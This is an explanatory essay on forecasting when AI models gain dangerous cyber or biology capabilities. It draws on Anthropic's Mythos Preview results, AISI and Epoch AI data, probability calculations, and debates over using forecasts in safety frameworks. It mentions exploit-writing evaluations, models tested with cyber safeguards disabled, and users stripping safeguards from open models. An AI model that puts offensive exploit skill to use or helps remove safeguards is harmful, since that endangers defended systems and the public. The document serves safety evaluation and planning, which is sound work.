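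The match between the cyber surprise and the general one is rough. Epoch AI's interval is also consistent with a cyber surprise nearly twice as large as the general one. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain, and the company says the choice of benchmarks is its largest source of uncertainty. But the evidence suggests that a forecaster would have been wrong mainly about the pace of general progress, and less about where cyber skills fall on the scale.

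*Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Claude Mythos fits the trend if one allows for its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was itself a break from it. An outsider could have predicted the jump only by knowing what Anthropic planned to train.

Even perfect knowledge of the general index would not have been enough to predict performance on a single task. Suppose Opus 4.6 made 400 attempts in the Firefox experiment, and the log-odds of success rise by 0.2 per index point, as they do on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

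| What the forecaster knows | Rise in the general index | Expected exploits in 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the earlier trend | 2.6 points | 3 |
| The actual rise | 11 points | 18 |

Mythos Preview wrote 181 exploits. Even if Opus 4.6 had been unlucky and its true success rate was three times the observed rate, the forecast based on the actual rise in general capability would be only about 50. Either success at this task rises much more steeply with general capability than the example assumes, or the model gained something specific to exploits. An average over 15 cyber benchmarks was seven months ahead of trend, while success at one task within it went from almost never happening to being routine.

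AISI saw another change of this kind later in the year. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. A forecaster could not have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that the later models would succeed so consistently.

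A general scale would also not have predicted that the alarm would come from cyber rather than biology. A forecaster would have needed to place on one scale both the point at which a model can exploit well-defended software and the point at which it gives real help with a biological weapon. The cyber threshold depends on what the model can do alone at a computer, while the biological one depends on what people can do with its advice in a laboratory. Knowing the exact difficulty of the relevant biology test questions would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

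### The odds that one capability comes first

Suppose nevertheless that forecasters have estimated both positions. They place a cyber capability at 178 on the general index, with a standard error of 6 points, and a biology capability at 184, with a standard error of 8. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the cyber capability comes first is

Φ( (184 − 178) / √(6² + 8²) ) = Φ(0.6) ≈ 73%

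where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that every model's ability in each field equals its general ability. If a model can be stronger or weaker in each field by an independent error of 10 points, the calculation becomes

Φ( 6 / √(6² + 8² + 10² + 10²) ) = Φ(0.35) ≈ 64%

To be 90 percent sure of the order, a forecaster would need a gap of about 13 points in the first case and 22 in the second. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, these gaps represent 11 and 19 months of progress.

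Knowing which capability is more likely to come first is less useful to a safety team than knowing what the next model might be able to do. Suppose the next model will score 180.

| What the next model has | No error specific to the field | Error of 10 points in each field |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability only | 44% | 35% |
| Biology capability only | 11% | 16% |
| Both | 19% | 21% |
| Neither | 26% | 27% |

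The single most likely result is a model with only the cyber capability. But a team that prepared only for that would face an unexpected biology capability in about a third of cases (31 or 38 percent). Adding the field-specific errors makes the order less certain and the biology capability more likely, because a model at 180 then has a better chance of being unusually strong in biology. These errors may well exceed 10 points when a developer has aimed post-training at one field.

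The two standard errors are the weakest part of the calculation, because forecasters have few past cases that show how far off their difficulty estimates are for capabilities no model has yet.

### Forecasting uplift from earlier studies

Developers need a different kind of forecast for uplift, because they can't repeat a study with human participants for every new model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes reusing the studies they have already done. Researchers would fit

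U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on a public benchmark and each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on it. For a new model, a developer would then need only the benchmark scores. It would run a new human study as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level.

This is a sensible way to decide which models need a full study, but there is little good data. The paper's own review finds that existing studies of harmful uplift have too few participants, lack control groups or use methods that can't be compared. With six studies and six benchmarks, the formula can usually fit all six results perfectly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift. Researchers could instead combine the benchmarks into one ability score and estimate a single β. But a general score would miss a jump confined to biology, so a separate score for each field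 would probably work better.

A straight line is also a poor fit for uplift, which can jump to infinity. If novices fail a task at its last step, better models may help them with every earlier step without anyone finishing. The groups with and without a model then both record zero successes until a model can help with the last step, when measured uplift jumps. Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring how many steps people complete.

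Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one. The paper suggests accepting a safer task only if it predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above, for example, 0.25. That is a low bar for predicting order, because an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, at which the safer task would put two results in the right order about two times in three.

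### Early warning or false reassurance

Developers already use comparisons of general capability in their safety decisions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company introduced its index partly to watch for this. When the slope rose with Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to decide whether AI was the cause. It concluded that it was not, for four reasons:

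- interviews with staff traced the gains to human research;
- the slope reflected the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it could not show what the model itself would add;
- staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, which the company thought would speed up overall progress less than twofold;
- early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own had shrunk on closer inspection.

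The point about timing is sound and limits any index used this way, because an acceleration caused by a model shows up only in its successors. The evidence from interviews is harder to judge. Anthropic calls it the most direct evidence but also the part it can least support in public, although it gave outside reviewers more detail.

Anthropic's tests of AI research skill were also inconclusive. Mythos Preview passed the level equivalent to eight hours of expert work on every task, and the 40-hour level on two thirds of them. Anthropic still judged, mainly from daily use, that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The scores reached the warning level before the model had the capability, whereas cyber capability arrived earlier than most trends implied.

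A second use, which relies more directly on a common order, is to judge a model's risk by comparing it with a more capable model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk remains low. This comparison is reassuring if the less capable model has no dangerous capability that the more capable one lacks, which is the pattern of a Guttman scale. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 directly, and the pattern held in cyber. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8 and 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. The same reasoning would be risky for a weaker model that a developer had trained intensively in one dangerous field.

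People who favour forecasts in safety frameworks see them as a way to schedule work. Running human studies and building hard enough tests both take months. When Mythos Preview arrived, AISI's cyber tasks were already too easy to measure it properly. A forecast that a capability might be a year away gives a developer a reason to start preparing now, and if the forecast is too early, the developer only loses the effort spent on a test that finds nothing. AISI similarly tracks the rate of cyber progress to help governments prepare.

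Critics have the opposite worry, that people will use a forecast as a reason to wait. In early 2026, a forecaster could have combined a near-zero success rate at writing exploits with a doubling time of several months and reached a reassuring estimate of when models would master the skill. AISI warns that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. A schedule tied to new releases can also fail. For example, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

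Both sides can be right if a framework moves tests earlier when a capability is forecast to be near, but doesn't cancel tests when it is forecast to be far away. The size of past surprises can show how much extra time to allow. Suppose a company expects a capability in 18 months and needs four months to run a human study. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for the cyber surprise is 13 months. If the capability arrived that much earlier than expected, the company would have only five months, so it would need to begin the study next month.

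Forecasting is easier once one model has the capability, because forecasters no longer have to guess whether it is possible or how hard it is. They only need to estimate when openly available models will catch up, which matters because users can remove those models' safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skill. The gap was narrower when it later tested two of the strongest open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government that learned of a new cyber capability in a closed model could use these figures to plan for its spread, and would probably have less than ten months before open models caught up.
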